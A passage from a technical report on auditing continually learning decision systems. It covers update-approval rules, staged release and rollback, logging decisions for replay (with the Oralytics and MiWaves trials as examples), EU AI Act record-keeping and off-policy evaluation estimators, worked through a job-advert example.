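| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version lost about 7 points when the proposals slowly got worse. Comparing only with the first version prevented that, but it did badly when the quality of proposals rose and fell, because an update could undo earlier improvements and still beat the original. Fairness improvements could be lost in the same way. If the certified policy had a fairness gap of 10 points and a later update cut it to 2, a check against the certified policy alone would let the gap return to 10.

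The rule in the last row compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. It also comes with a guarantee. Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Each set of tests has some probability of letting a bad update through, and the rule keeps the sum of these probabilities within a fixed budget:

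sum of α for all tests in the current window ≤ 0.2

The window covers the last 15 time steps, so the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps is at most 0.2. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Without a window, the budget would run out and almost no updates could pass. A second rule allows more risk after each proven improvement, and it performed similarly in these simulations.

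The guarantee can lower performance. When every proposal was a large improvement, the cautious rule's average was 3.7 points below that of approving everything (last column). The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, the cautious rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version. This is a serious limitation for personalization systems, which can change their users. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

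### Learning which updates to approve

The best approval rule depends on how quickly the population changes and how good the proposals are, which nobody knows beforehand. Feng's 2020 paper therefore lets software learn which rule to use. It runs several rules side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives each a weight. After each batch of patients, it adjusts the weights:

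new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

Here the loss is the rule's average error on the batch, and λ (lambda) controls how fast the weights change. With λ at 1.6, roughly the value in the simulations, if one rule's loss is 0.2 higher than another's on every batch, its weight relative to the other falls by 27% after one batch and 96% after ten.

The software can also abstain from making a prediction, leaving a doctor to decide without it. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss of δ (delta). Feng proves that, as long as the population shifts by only a limited amount at each step, the expected average loss never exceeds δ + ε, where ε (epsilon) is now a margin chosen in advance.

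This guarantee is loose. In the simulations, δ equalled the first approved model's loss and ε was 60% of δ, so the average loss could have been 60% higher than the original model's without breaking the guarantee. The actual results were better. Choosing from twelve candidate rules, the software did at least as well as the best of four fixed rules in all four simulated settings.

On real data, Feng's method was safe but not the best. In the intensive-care data, approving every quarterly retraining gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for Feng's method. On the Yelp reviews, repeated statistical tests did slightly better than Feng's method. The main argument for the method is that an organization could not have known in advance which simpler rule would do best.

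The method would need changes before it could run on the job site. It assumes that the correct answer for every case eventually becomes known, as it does when a patient survives or dies, but no one finds out whether a visitor to the site would have clicked the other advert. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. If the loss counted only missed clicks, the software could approve the settled policy, which increases clicks but opens a 54-point gap, so the loss would have to include the gap as well.

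### Staged release, held-back groups and rollback

Software companies have practical counterparts to these approval rules. In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the rest get it if nothing goes wrong. Meta's slowest release route first runs the new version on 10% of its servers for 15 minutes.

A staged release is good at finding crashes and sudden large drops in performance. Suppose the job site, with 100,000 visitors a day, sends 1% of them to a new version for one day. With 1,000 visitors, the engineers could reliably detect a fall in the click rate only if it exceeded about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of all clicks. A 54-point gap between the groups would be obvious in the same sample, but only if the engineers asked visitors which group they belonged to and compared the results.

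Short trials are worse at finding slow effects on users. Suppose the news app's certified version shows only calm posts, and its engineers test the bandit that explores provocative ones. After one visit, the bandit has hooked 5% of its users and averages 0.495 clicks, almost the same as the certified version's 0.5. After ten visits it has hooked 40%, and by the thirteenth almost everyone. Extending the trial doesn't help if the engineers look only at clicks, because by then the bandit gets nearly 0.9 clicks per visit, which looks like a large improvement.

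A held-back group can reveal such effects. Its members keep the certified policy for months while everyone else gets the learning system. The engineers can then check whether users have changed by briefly showing people from both groups the same posts. In the news app, a provocative post would get 0.9 clicks from a hooked user and 0.4 from someone in the held-back group. The test would hook the held-back users who took part, so it should include only a few of them.

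The held-back group also helps separate the effects of learning from those of outside events. Suppose people click 10% less on everything in January. The job site's click rate would fall from 5.47% to 4.92%, which might look like the result of a bad update. But the held-back group's rate would also fall, from 5.2% to 4.68%, so the learned policy would still be ahead.

Holding back 1% of the job site's visitors would mean about three fewer clicks a day. The loss would be greater in medicine, where the held-back patients might miss a real improvement. The certified policy may also become outdated, as the locked Yelp model did. And the groups can affect each other. If both adverts have fixed budgets, showing H more often to most visitors may leave less of H's budget for the held-back group.

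If any of these checks finds a problem, engineers can roll the system back to an earlier version. In its 2024 version, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for doing so. Rollback works well for a broken release, but less well for something the system has learned. If the job site restored its certified policy and went on learning, it would favour L in the south again. To prevent this, the engineers would also have to change the learning rule or add limits to it.

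Rollback also does not undo an update's effects on users. People who got hooked on the news app stay hooked when the calm version returns, and a bandit that resumed exploring would soon detect this. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the political effects of switching it on.

Finally, engineers can restore only a version they have saved. ByteDance backed up Monolith daily, so its engineers could have restored the previous day's version, but not the exact state the system was in when it made a particular decision.

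## Recording decisions and updates so that they can be replayed

An auditor who wants to know why a visitor saw the lower-paid advert last spring needs the policy running at that moment and the information it had about them. Replay means feeding the recorded information back into a saved copy of the policy and checking that the same decision comes out. It works only if the company kept the right records at the time, since nobody can reconstruct most of them later.

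### What to record

Take the southern visitor whose click reversed the odds for a whole district. The job site would need these records of the decision:

| Record | For this visit | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context as the system saw it | South | Whether the policy treated visitors with the same data alike |
| Available actions | H and L | Whether people who missed H did so because of the policy or because H's budget had run out |
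| Action taken | H | Which advert the visitor saw |
| Propensity | 0.05 | Whether seeing H was typical or a rare draw |
| Policy version | 2001 | Which update led to the decision |
| Random seed | 417 | Whether the draw produced H or something overrode it |
| Reward and its delay | 1 click, after 40 seconds | Which updates could have learned from the click |

The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. The same seed always gives the same draws.

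The update that followed needs its own records:

| Record | For this update | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | The visit and its click | Whether the learner counted every visit once |
| Code version | 3.2 | Whether the policy changed because of new data or a new program |
| Parameters before | H: 50 clicks in 1,001; L: 50 in 1,000 | Whether this update caused the change or an earlier one did |
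| Parameters after | H: 51 clicks in 1,002; L: 50 in 1,000 | Whether the servers ran the policy that training produced |

Recording the propensity separately is useful even though an auditor could calculate it from the policy version and the context, because the auditor can then compare the calculated value with the recorded one. If the company has lost the saved policy, the auditor can still use the recorded propensity to estimate what a different policy would have achieved.

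### Replaying one decision

1. The auditor loads version 2001. Its click rates for the south are 4.995% for H and 5.000% for L, so L leads.
2. Given "south", the policy gives H a probability of 0.05. The log has the same figure.
3. Seed 417 produces the number 0.031. The site shows H when this number is below H's probability, so the visitor gets H, as in the log.
4. The auditor adds the visit and the click to the counts. H now has 51 clicks in 1,002 showings and takes the lead, which matches the saved parameters of version 2002.

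The records have to be exact when two actions are nearly tied. If the company had rounded its saved click rates to one decimal place, both adverts would have been recorded at 5.0% and the auditor could not have told which had the higher rate.

The step where a replay differs from the log narrows down the cause. If step 2 gives 0.95 instead of 0.05, the site may have been running an unrecorded release, or somebody may have changed the visitor's district since. If the probability matches but the draw gives L, a bug or a business rule, like the pinned stories at MSN, may have overridden the policy's choice, or someone may have edited the log. If version 2002 credits H with 52 clicks, the learner probably counted one click twice.

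A single mismatch seldom shows which explanation is right, but the pattern across many visits often does. An unrecorded release would affect every decision after a certain time, and a bug would affect every decision of a certain kind. Edited entries are more likely to be scattered.

Seeds make such edits much easier to find. Suppose the company changed 50 of each day's southern entries from L to H to make the site look fairer. With about 50,000 southern visitors a day, H should come up about 2,500 times, but chance typically moves that total by about 49 either way, so an extra 50 would not stand out. With the seeds, each of the 50 changed entries would fail the replay.

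The job site would pass all of these checks even with a 54-point gap between the groups, because replay shows only whether the software followed its own rules.

### The Oralytics trial

A dental-health trial in Los Angeles provides a detailed public example. It tested Oralytics, a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt encouraging them to look after their teeth. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) described the system in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* while the main trial was running. They gave the trial's size as 70 people, but 79 had enrolled by the time it ended in July 2024. Each person took part for 70 days, or 140 decisions.

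The algorithm used Thompson sampling with one model for everybody and updated it every Sunday with all the data so far. The context was the time of day, the person's brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for sending too many prompts. The designers kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8 so that both sending and not sending a prompt would keep producing data for later analysis.

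*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) lists what the database held. For each decision, the database stored the probability, policy number, seed and context that the algorithm had used. If the algorithm had relied on an estimate of someone's recent brushing, the database kept both the estimate and the true figure that arrived later. It also recorded the new parameters from each update and, for each row of training data, the update that first used it. The team also saved code versions.

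These records were good enough to replay the learning in full. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers recalculated the parameters after each update and matched them against the logs. It helped that the model had only 15 coefficients.

The system also had fallbacks for failures. Every morning it drew up a 70-day schedule of prompts, and each phone kept the latest schedule it had received. A phone that could not get a new schedule followed the old one, which used guesses about the person's recent behaviour for the first two weeks and a probability of 0.5 after that. If the system could not draw up a schedule from the policy, it used 0.5 throughout. To replay a decision, an auditor therefore has to know which schedule the phone was following, which the database also recorded. The system stored malformed data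 but left them out of the update.

The team sorted possible faults into three levels of alarm:

- Red faults harm participants or ruin the data for research, for example if the database fails to save. They need attention at once.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. The fallbacks keep prompts going in the meantime, so engineers have longer to respond.
- Green faults need documenting so that later analyses can allow for them.

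Trella and colleagues describe two faults that monitoring found. The first set off a yellow alarm because the algorithm could not get data on a participant's app use. As more people joined, the algorithm had begun to exceed a limit on requests per minute, and the central program was sending back empty replies. The second, a green fault, came to light when staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The central program had not waited long enough for everyone's schedule and had sent some phones blank ones. Engineers fixed this the next business day and recorded which people and decisions it had affected. In this second case the algorithm had worked correctly, so replaying its decisions would not have revealed that some people were getting no prompts.

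### Later results from the trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven faults over the whole trial. The largest were two outages of two days each, which affected 23 and 24 people. The list also has a record-keeping problem, because five entries are dated November and December 2024, months after the trial ended. More seriously, the list omits an engineering fault that saved seven people's data incorrectly and made it unusable, so the alarms may have missed that fault.

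Trella and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain what the algorithm seemed to have learned. They re-ran it 500 times in simulated trials where prompts made no difference in a given situation, then compared the results with the actual trial. The algorithm had come to favour evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and chance did not explain this. It seemed to have learned something similar about mornings for people who had received more prompts, but chance could have produced that trend. The same test on the job site could show whether L's lead in the south was due to chance.

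A good log can also expose a flaw in the design. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found 1,808 half-day periods in which someone both received a prompt and brushed their teeth. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The system timed its prompts by the routines people reported at the start and never updated those routines. Published accounts differ on whether prompts went out at the reported brushing time or an hour before it, so the record of actual delivery times matters. In a follow-up trial, the system sends prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to send them.

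Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten people because synchronization faults delivered messages outside their 70 days. For the other 69, the system sent a prompt in 34% of periods. If every decision had been an independent draw at that rate, several people would have gone a week without a prompt by chance, which should have set off a red alarm. The team reported no such case. The algorithm may have sent more prompts to people who had recently received few, or staff, who were checking for week-long gaps by hand, may have missed some.

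### MiWaves

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis. MiWaves had 122 participants for 30 days each and updated its policy daily. Its engineers had more time to prepare and automated the red checks.

On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing this on to the algorithm, so participant A got the decision meant for participant B. An auditor would catch this only by comparing the algorithm's list of participants with the people who received the messages.

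The system crashed twice when the cloud computer ran short of memory, and the engineers then added a red alarm for low memory. When a crash interrupted a daily update, the system kept using the previous parameters because it had not marked the update as successful. The database recorded the time of the next successful update, so an auditor can tell which policy was in force until then.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a bug that made MiWaves get the time of day wrong. The engineers released a corrected version during the trial and gave it a new version number. An auditor needs the faulty code to replay the decisions made before the fix, so a company has to keep faulty versions of its code even after correcting them.

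### Overwritten, late and bulky data

HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, sometimes had to estimate people's recent step counts because the real counts were late. When the real counts arrived, the system replaced the estimates with them. This made the data more accurate, but as Ghosh and colleagues explain, researchers could no longer reconstruct the decisions. A company that keeps only a current profile of each user has the same problem. If a visitor to the job site moves from north to south and the site overwrites the district, a replay of last month's decision will give H a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95.

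Late rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose the southern visitor's click reached the site only after the next southern visitor had arrived. The site would have shown that next visitor H with probability 0.05, but a replay that already included the click would calculate the probability as 0.95. The auditor has to know when each reward arrived and which update first used it.

The job site would need only about 18 gigabytes of storage a year to record 100,000 visits a day at 500 bytes a decision. Large recommenders have far more to save, mainly their parameters, but they don't need to save a complete copy after every update. If ByteDance had kept the small updates that Monolith sent out each minute, an auditor could in principle have started from the daily backup and applied them in order. The result might still differ slightly from the original, because the order in which chips add numbers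 can affect the last few digits.

A company could also keep full records for only a random sample of decisions. That would be enough to check individual decisions, but replaying an update requires all the data that went into it. If a wearable device has no room to store its raw sensor data, Ghosh and colleagues recommend saving the summaries the algorithm used and the code that produced them.

### What the AI Act requires

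The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the requirement that these logs support post-market monitoring, allow the organizations using the system to monitor its operation, and help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification.

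Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, and the list includes neither propensities nor update records. Propensities are also missing from the usual contents of logs, which *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.

A provider may still need propensities for the article's purposes, such as noticing when H's probability leaves a promised range. Without them, someone would have to infer that probability from how often H appeared. The provider may also need update records, since it is hard to identify a modification without knowing what changed. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, links Article 12 to identifying the datasets used and reconstructing how a model was made, but this is the institute's interpretation and the article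 does not say it explicitly.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months could be too short for a system that learns slowly. In the job site's small third district, it takes 186 days of equal showings to settle which advert does better, and by then a provider that kept logs for only six months would be deleting records of the first visits behind that result. Most social media feeds are not high-risk, so neither article applies to them.

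### Erasure requests and tamper-evident logs

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but not when a company has a legal duty to keep it. Article 19's six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, so each law seems to make an exception for the other.

If the southern visitor had their record erased, replaying the update would give H 50 clicks in 1,001 showings, while the saved parameters have 51 in 1,002. An auditor could mistake the extra click for a fabricated one. The job site could avoid this by deleting whatever identifies the visitor and keeping the anonymous count.

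There is no such easy solution for a neural network that learns from whole browsing histories. The company could record that an erasure took place and keep the parameters from before and after the update. It could then replay later decisions, but not the update itself. But those parameters would still carry the influence of the erased data. If the company also had to remove that influence, it would have to retrain the model and destroy the old versions, and nobody could then replay the decisions those versions had made.

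Auditors also need some assurance that nobody rewrote the log before they saw it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A company could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so it should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider such as a regulator. Auditors can then detect later edits, but not entries that were false from the start.

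Erasing an entry would break the chain too, so the company can keep personal data in a separate store and put only hashes of it in the log. It also has to mix a secret random number into each hash and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise, anyone could work out which hash stood for "south" by hashing the names of both districts.

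## Estimating from logs what another policy would have done

A replay shows what the job site did. To judge what learning has changed, an auditor also needs to know what would have happened to the same visitors under the certified policy, which showed H and L equally often. Running that policy again on some users would take time and wouldn't show how last spring's visitors would have fared under it. Off-policy evaluation instead uses the existing log of one policy to estimate what a different policy would have achieved.

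Simple averages from the log mislead because the policy chose who saw what. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two logs covering the same 12,472 people and 5,486 short videos. The average watch ratio was 0.336 when the recommender picked the videos and 0.133 when the platform inserted them at random. Adjusting for each user's habits and for the overall level removed 80% of the error in the figures for each category of video, but only 21% of the error in how the categories compared with one another.

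### Keeping only the records that match

The simplest remedy requires a log from a policy that chose uniformly at random. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) go through such a log one record at a time and compute what the candidate policy would have shown. They keep the record only if that matches what the visitor saw. The average reward in the kept records estimates the candidate's reward. The literature often calls this matching estimator "replay", but unlike an auditor's replay, it does not reproduce past decisions.

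On assessment day, the job site chose between H and L at random. Suppose its log for that day holds 10,000 northern visits. The settled policy, which shows H with probability 0.95, would make the same choice as the log in about half of them, roughly 4,750 showings of H and 250 of L. The average click rate in those matching visits is 5.95%, which is the settled policy's actual rate in the north. The assessor could have estimated this rate without running the settled policy on any visitors.

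With K possible actions, the method keeps only one record in K. Li and colleagues tested it on about 40 million events from Yahoo's front page, where editors supplied about 20 articles at a time. The estimated click rates were very close to those of a policy running live on the same days. For a fair comparison, they had to count a user's repeated views of an article as one, since people may tire of an article they keep seeing.

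The matching estimator can also test a learner, which then updates only on the kept records. An assessor could use this to see how an update rule would change the policy. But *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that this method misjudges learners when content changes quickly. A news story may last only hours, and a learner that gets one visit in 20 has far fewer chances to learn about it than it would in live use.

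The auditor usually needs to estimate the other way, from the learner's log back to the certified policy, and plain matching fails there. In 10,000 northern visits under the settled policy, a 50/50 policy would again match about 4,750 showings of H and 250 of L, giving an estimate of 5.95% when the right answer is 5.5%. Li and colleagues note that discarding some records at random can correct this. Here the auditor would have to discard 9,000 of the 10,000 records, leaving 500 for each advert.

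### Weighting records by their propensities

Inverse propensity weighting keeps all the records and counts some more than others. Each record's weight is the probability that the candidate policy would have taken the logged action, divided by the propensity:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here π is the candidate policy, p is the propensity, and the sum runs over n records with context x, action a and reward r. The formula works because an action appears in the log with frequency p. Weighting each record by π/p turns that frequency into π, so on average each action counts as often as the candidate would have taken it.

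For the certified policy in the north, the calculation is:

| Advert | Records | Clicks | Propensity | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 9,500 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 | 300 |
| L | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 | 250 |

The total is 550 clicks in 10,000 visits, or 5.5%.

The method assumes that the recorded propensities are correct and that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate policy might take. It also assumes that showing one visitor something else would not have changed who came next or how they responded.

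*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) applied such weights to search adverts on Microsoft's Bing. An advert needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the engineers multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and logged 22 million pages. They then estimated how many adverts, clicks and dollars Bing would have had with other minimums. The results of a live test with minimums about 18% lower closely matched the estimates. The same log could be used to answer many questions that nobody had thought of when the engineers collected it, which is useful to an auditor who arrives later.

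### Adding a model of the reward

A different approach, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the reward of each action and averages its predictions for the actions the candidate would take. It needs no propensities, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them:

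estimate = average of [predicted reward under the candidate + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

Suppose the auditor's model predicts a 6% click rate for L in the north, when the true rate is 5%. The direct method then gives an estimate of 6.0% for the certified policy. The doubly robust method corrects this using the 500 visitors who saw L, whose click rate was one percentage point lower than predicted. With a weight of 10, this difference lowers the estimate by half a point, to the correct 5.5%. The table also shows what happens if the log wrongly records L's propensity as 0.04 instead of 0.05.

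| What is wrong | Propensity weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.50% | 5.50% | 5.50% |
| The model | 5.50% | 6.00% | 5.50% |
| The propensities | 6.09% | 5.50% | 5.50% |
| Both | 6.09% | 6.00% | 5.38% |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the combined estimator depends on the product of the two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small.

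The combination can also make estimates less noisy. On nine public datasets where the true answer was known, its typical error was smaller than that of propensity weighting in seven, the same in one and slightly larger in one. It would reduce the job site's noise only slightly, though. Even a perfect model can't predict which visitor will click, and with click rates near 5%, that unpredictability causes most of the noise. In the north, a perfect model would cut the variance by only about 4%.

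### How much a log is worth

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few records. The effective sample size measures the damage by giving the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a 50/50 candidate and two adverts, this is 4p(1 − p) times the number of records, where p is the propensity of either advert. That gives about 1,900 for the 10,000 northern records. If the site explored less, with propensities of 0.995 and 0.005, it would give about 200.

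With 1,900 effective records, the 95% margin of error on the certified policy's click rate is about one percentage point. With 200 it is over three points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 5.5%. More traffic can narrow the margin. To show that the settled policy beats the certified one in the north, an auditor needs about 42,500 records in the first case, which the site collects in less than a day, and about 400,000 in the second, which takes eight days.

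If the site stopped exploring, more traffic would not help. The northern log would contain only H, so L's click rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. The auditor could conclude only that the certified policy's click rate would have been between 3% and 53%. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such logs are common in real systems with many possible actions, and that learning methods can fail badly on them.

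To detect the problem, Bottou and colleagues drop records whose weights exceed a ceiling, then calculate the most that the dropped records could change the estimate. If most of the uncertainty comes from the dropped records, the system has to explore more, because collecting more of the same data won't help. If most of it comes from the records they kept, a longer log is enough.

An auditor can use older data from a time when the policy was different, such as the assessment-day log, only if people still respond as they did then. An audit for drift can't assume that, so a system has to keep exploring if its operator wants it to be auditable from its logs.

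### The cost and ethics of exploring

On the job site, exploring by showing the trailing advert with a 5% chance loses about 30 clicks a day out of 5,500. Cutting the chance to 0.5% would recover 27 of them but make each northern record about a tenth as useful to an auditor.

Exploring among many options can reduce performance far more. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports that visitors to the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN clicked 0.50% of the items chosen by Thompson sampling and 0.35% of those chosen uniformly at random. Milder randomization can do little harm. In the Bing experiment, it slightly increased the number of adverts above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

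Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out which exploration gives the most accurate estimates in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. If nothing is known about the candidate policy or the rewards, uniform randomization is the safest choice. If both are known, the probability of logging each action should be proportional to the candidate's probability of choosing it times the square root of its reward rate. For the certified policy in the north, that means showing H 52% of the time, so the auditor would get the best log by running something close to the certified policy itself. Douglas and colleagues suggest a compromise of "soft-greedy" policies, which favour the actions that look best but still sometimes choose the others.

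A company may explore in ways that serve its own needs but not an auditor's. In one simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a log restricted to the ten most promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a log that chose items uniformly. But the candidate policy in that simulation also recommended only ten top items. An auditor would learn nothing from such a log about the other 9,990 items, even if the certified policy recommended some of them.

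Exploration also raises an ethical problem, because it deliberately gives some people an option that looks worse. How serious this is depends on what "worse" means. On the job site, the trailing advert in the south is for the higher-paid job, so exploration shows some southerners an advert they would otherwise miss. In the news app, a single provocative post hooks a new user, so a 5% chance of being shown one is a real harm.

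A comparison with the certified policy requires exploring only the actions that policy would take. If the certified policy showed only calm posts, the app needs to keep showing some calm posts, but it doesn't have to show anyone a provocative one for the audit. If an action that the assessor accepted has since turned out to be harmful, the company should stop taking it, even though the comparison will be weaker.

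Protecting people from exploration also makes it harder to audit how another policy would affect them, because the log contains less data about them. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial that gives a new treatment to one in five patients, but to only one in 1,000 of those in a small high-risk group. Each treated patient from that group then has a weight of 1,000 when researchers estimate how well the treatment would work for everyone.

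### Estimating a gap between groups

An auditor can apply the weights to any quantity in the log, and so can estimate unequal outcomes as well as average clicks. The auditor can estimate what share of each group would have seen H without the weights, by applying the certified policy to the recorded districts. The weights are necessary for anything that depends on how people respond, such as how many click through to the higher-paid job.

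Suppose 10,000 visitors from each group have stated their group, and the auditor counts clicks on H. The expected figures are:

| Group | H clicks, north (weight 0.53) | H clicks, south (weight 10) | Rate now | Estimated rate under the certified policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 4.8 | 4.6% | (240 + 48) / 10,000 = 2.9% |
| B | 114 | 19.2 | 1.3% | (60 + 192) / 10,000 = 2.5% |

Learning has widened the gap from about 0.4 points under the certified policy to 3.3. The estimate for group B depends mostly on 19 southern clicks, so the 0.4-point gap has a margin of error of about one point. An auditor can therefore conclude that the gap has grown, but can't tell whether the certified policy had one.

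A policy's average reward can hide a widening gap between groups. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) trained policies on logs made from public datasets. On income data with random logging, men's and women's average rewards began almost equal, at about 0.50. After training, one gender's average was 0.90 and the other's was 0.74, so the gap had grown from 0.003 to 0.165. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) also reports separate estimates for subgroups, Jordanians and Syrians. It estimates the improvement over a randomized baseline directly, which keeps the variance steadier than estimating the new policy's value alone. A certified 50/50 policy would be a natural baseline.

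### Why a learner's data mislead

An auditor may only want to know each advert's own click rate. On the job site, dividing an advert's clicks by its showings tends to underestimate that rate if a learner collected the data, even within a single district.

Suppose two adverts both have a true click rate of 5%, and the site shows each 1,000 times before it starts to favour the leader. By chance, one advert gets 60 clicks and the other gets 40. Of the next 10,000 visitors, 9,500 see the lucky advert and 500 see the unlucky one, and both adverts get clicks at the true rate. The lucky advert ends with 535 clicks in 10,500 showings, or 5.1%, and the unlucky one with 65 in 1,500, or 4.3%. Each advert is equally likely to be the lucky one, so its expected estimate is 4.7%, below the true 5%. The estimate is too low on average because the site collects plenty of new data to correct the lucky advert's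 high early rate, but little to correct the unlucky advert's low one.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) analyses a very similar example. Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias. In the example above, it gives 5.17% for the lucky advert and 4.83% for the unlucky one, which average exactly 5%. But the second figure is much noisier than the first, because it relies on a few clicks, each weighted by 20. The noise therefore depends on the advert's early luck, so standard confidence intervals can be wrong.

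Hadad and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to periods when an advert's propensity was low. The simplest version multiplies each record's contribution by the square root of the propensity. A showing at a propensity of 0.05 then counts about three times as much as one at 0.5, instead of ten times. This introduces a small bias that disappears as data accumulate. In their simulations, the intervals had roughly the right coverage. The proof requires that propensities not shrink too fast. Epsilon-greedy meets this condition, but Thompson sampling may need a minimum propensity to do so.

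These intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who checks every week and stops when the result looks alarming needs the method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, whose intervals are valid at all sample sizes at once, even as the learner keeps changing. These intervals also remain valid when weights are very large, but not when propensities are zero, so auditors can't use them for learners that always take the highest-scoring action.

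A policy that never settles can still make estimates behave erratically, as *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows with a numerical example. The job site's southern policy could cause this for weeks while the two adverts swap places. A 2026 version of the paper adds that the gains from a reward model are harder to guarantee when the logging policy keeps changing. Estimating what a different *learner* would have achieved is harder still, because its choices depend on data it never collected. According to *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, existing intervals are often too narrow for this, and a simulator fitted to the log can do better if the calculation allows for the simulator's errors.

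### Accuracy on real logs

To test these estimators properly, researchers need logs from two policies that ran side by side, so they can estimate one policy's results from the other's log and check the answer. Saito and colleagues published such logs from ZOZOTOWN, about 26 million records from one week in 2019. The table shows how well four methods recovered the random policy's click rate of 0.35% from the log of the learner, which used Thompson sampling. The task is much like estimating the certified policy's results from the job site's current log.

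| Method | Typical error with 10,000 records | With 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | 54% of the true rate | 14% |
| Direct method | 23% | 29% |
| Doubly robust | 34% | 14% |
| Doubly robust, with large weights reduced | 22% | 9% |

More data did not help the direct method, probably because its error came mostly from the model. In the shop's separate men's and women's campaigns, the direct method was best with 10,000 records, and the last method in the table was best with 300,000. An auditor has no true answer to check the estimates against, so the choice of method is a source of error. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results may also be tempted to pick the method that gives the result they prefer.

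With an error of 9%, an auditor would be unable to detect the job site's overall gain from learning, which is 5%. But clicks there are about 15 times as common as on ZOZOTOWN, so the same number of records would give a more precise estimate.

Evidence from real systems is still limited. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) says suitable public datasets are scarce and relies on simulations and the ZOZOTOWN data. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) reports a wide consensus that estimates from old logs are far less accurate than live A/B tests, and that companies mostly use them to decide what to test live. Auditors could likewise ask for a live comparison when an estimate suggests a problem.

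### Effects that build up over many visits

All of these estimates change one decision and assume the user stays the same. Waudby-Smith and colleagues formally require that past actions not affect later contexts or rewards. Bottou and colleagues ask how Bing would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The live test that confirmed their estimates randomized individual pages instead of users, so it also left out any gradual change in users.

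In the news app, this assumption hides the change in users that an auditor is looking for. Weighted records from new users make showing provocative posts look like a mistake, but weighted records from a few weeks later, when nearly everyone is hooked, make it look far better than the certified calm policy. Both estimates are accurate for the users in the log at the time, and neither shows that the app changed them.

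To capture such effects, an auditor has to compare whole sequences of visits. A user's history then gets the product of the weights at every step:

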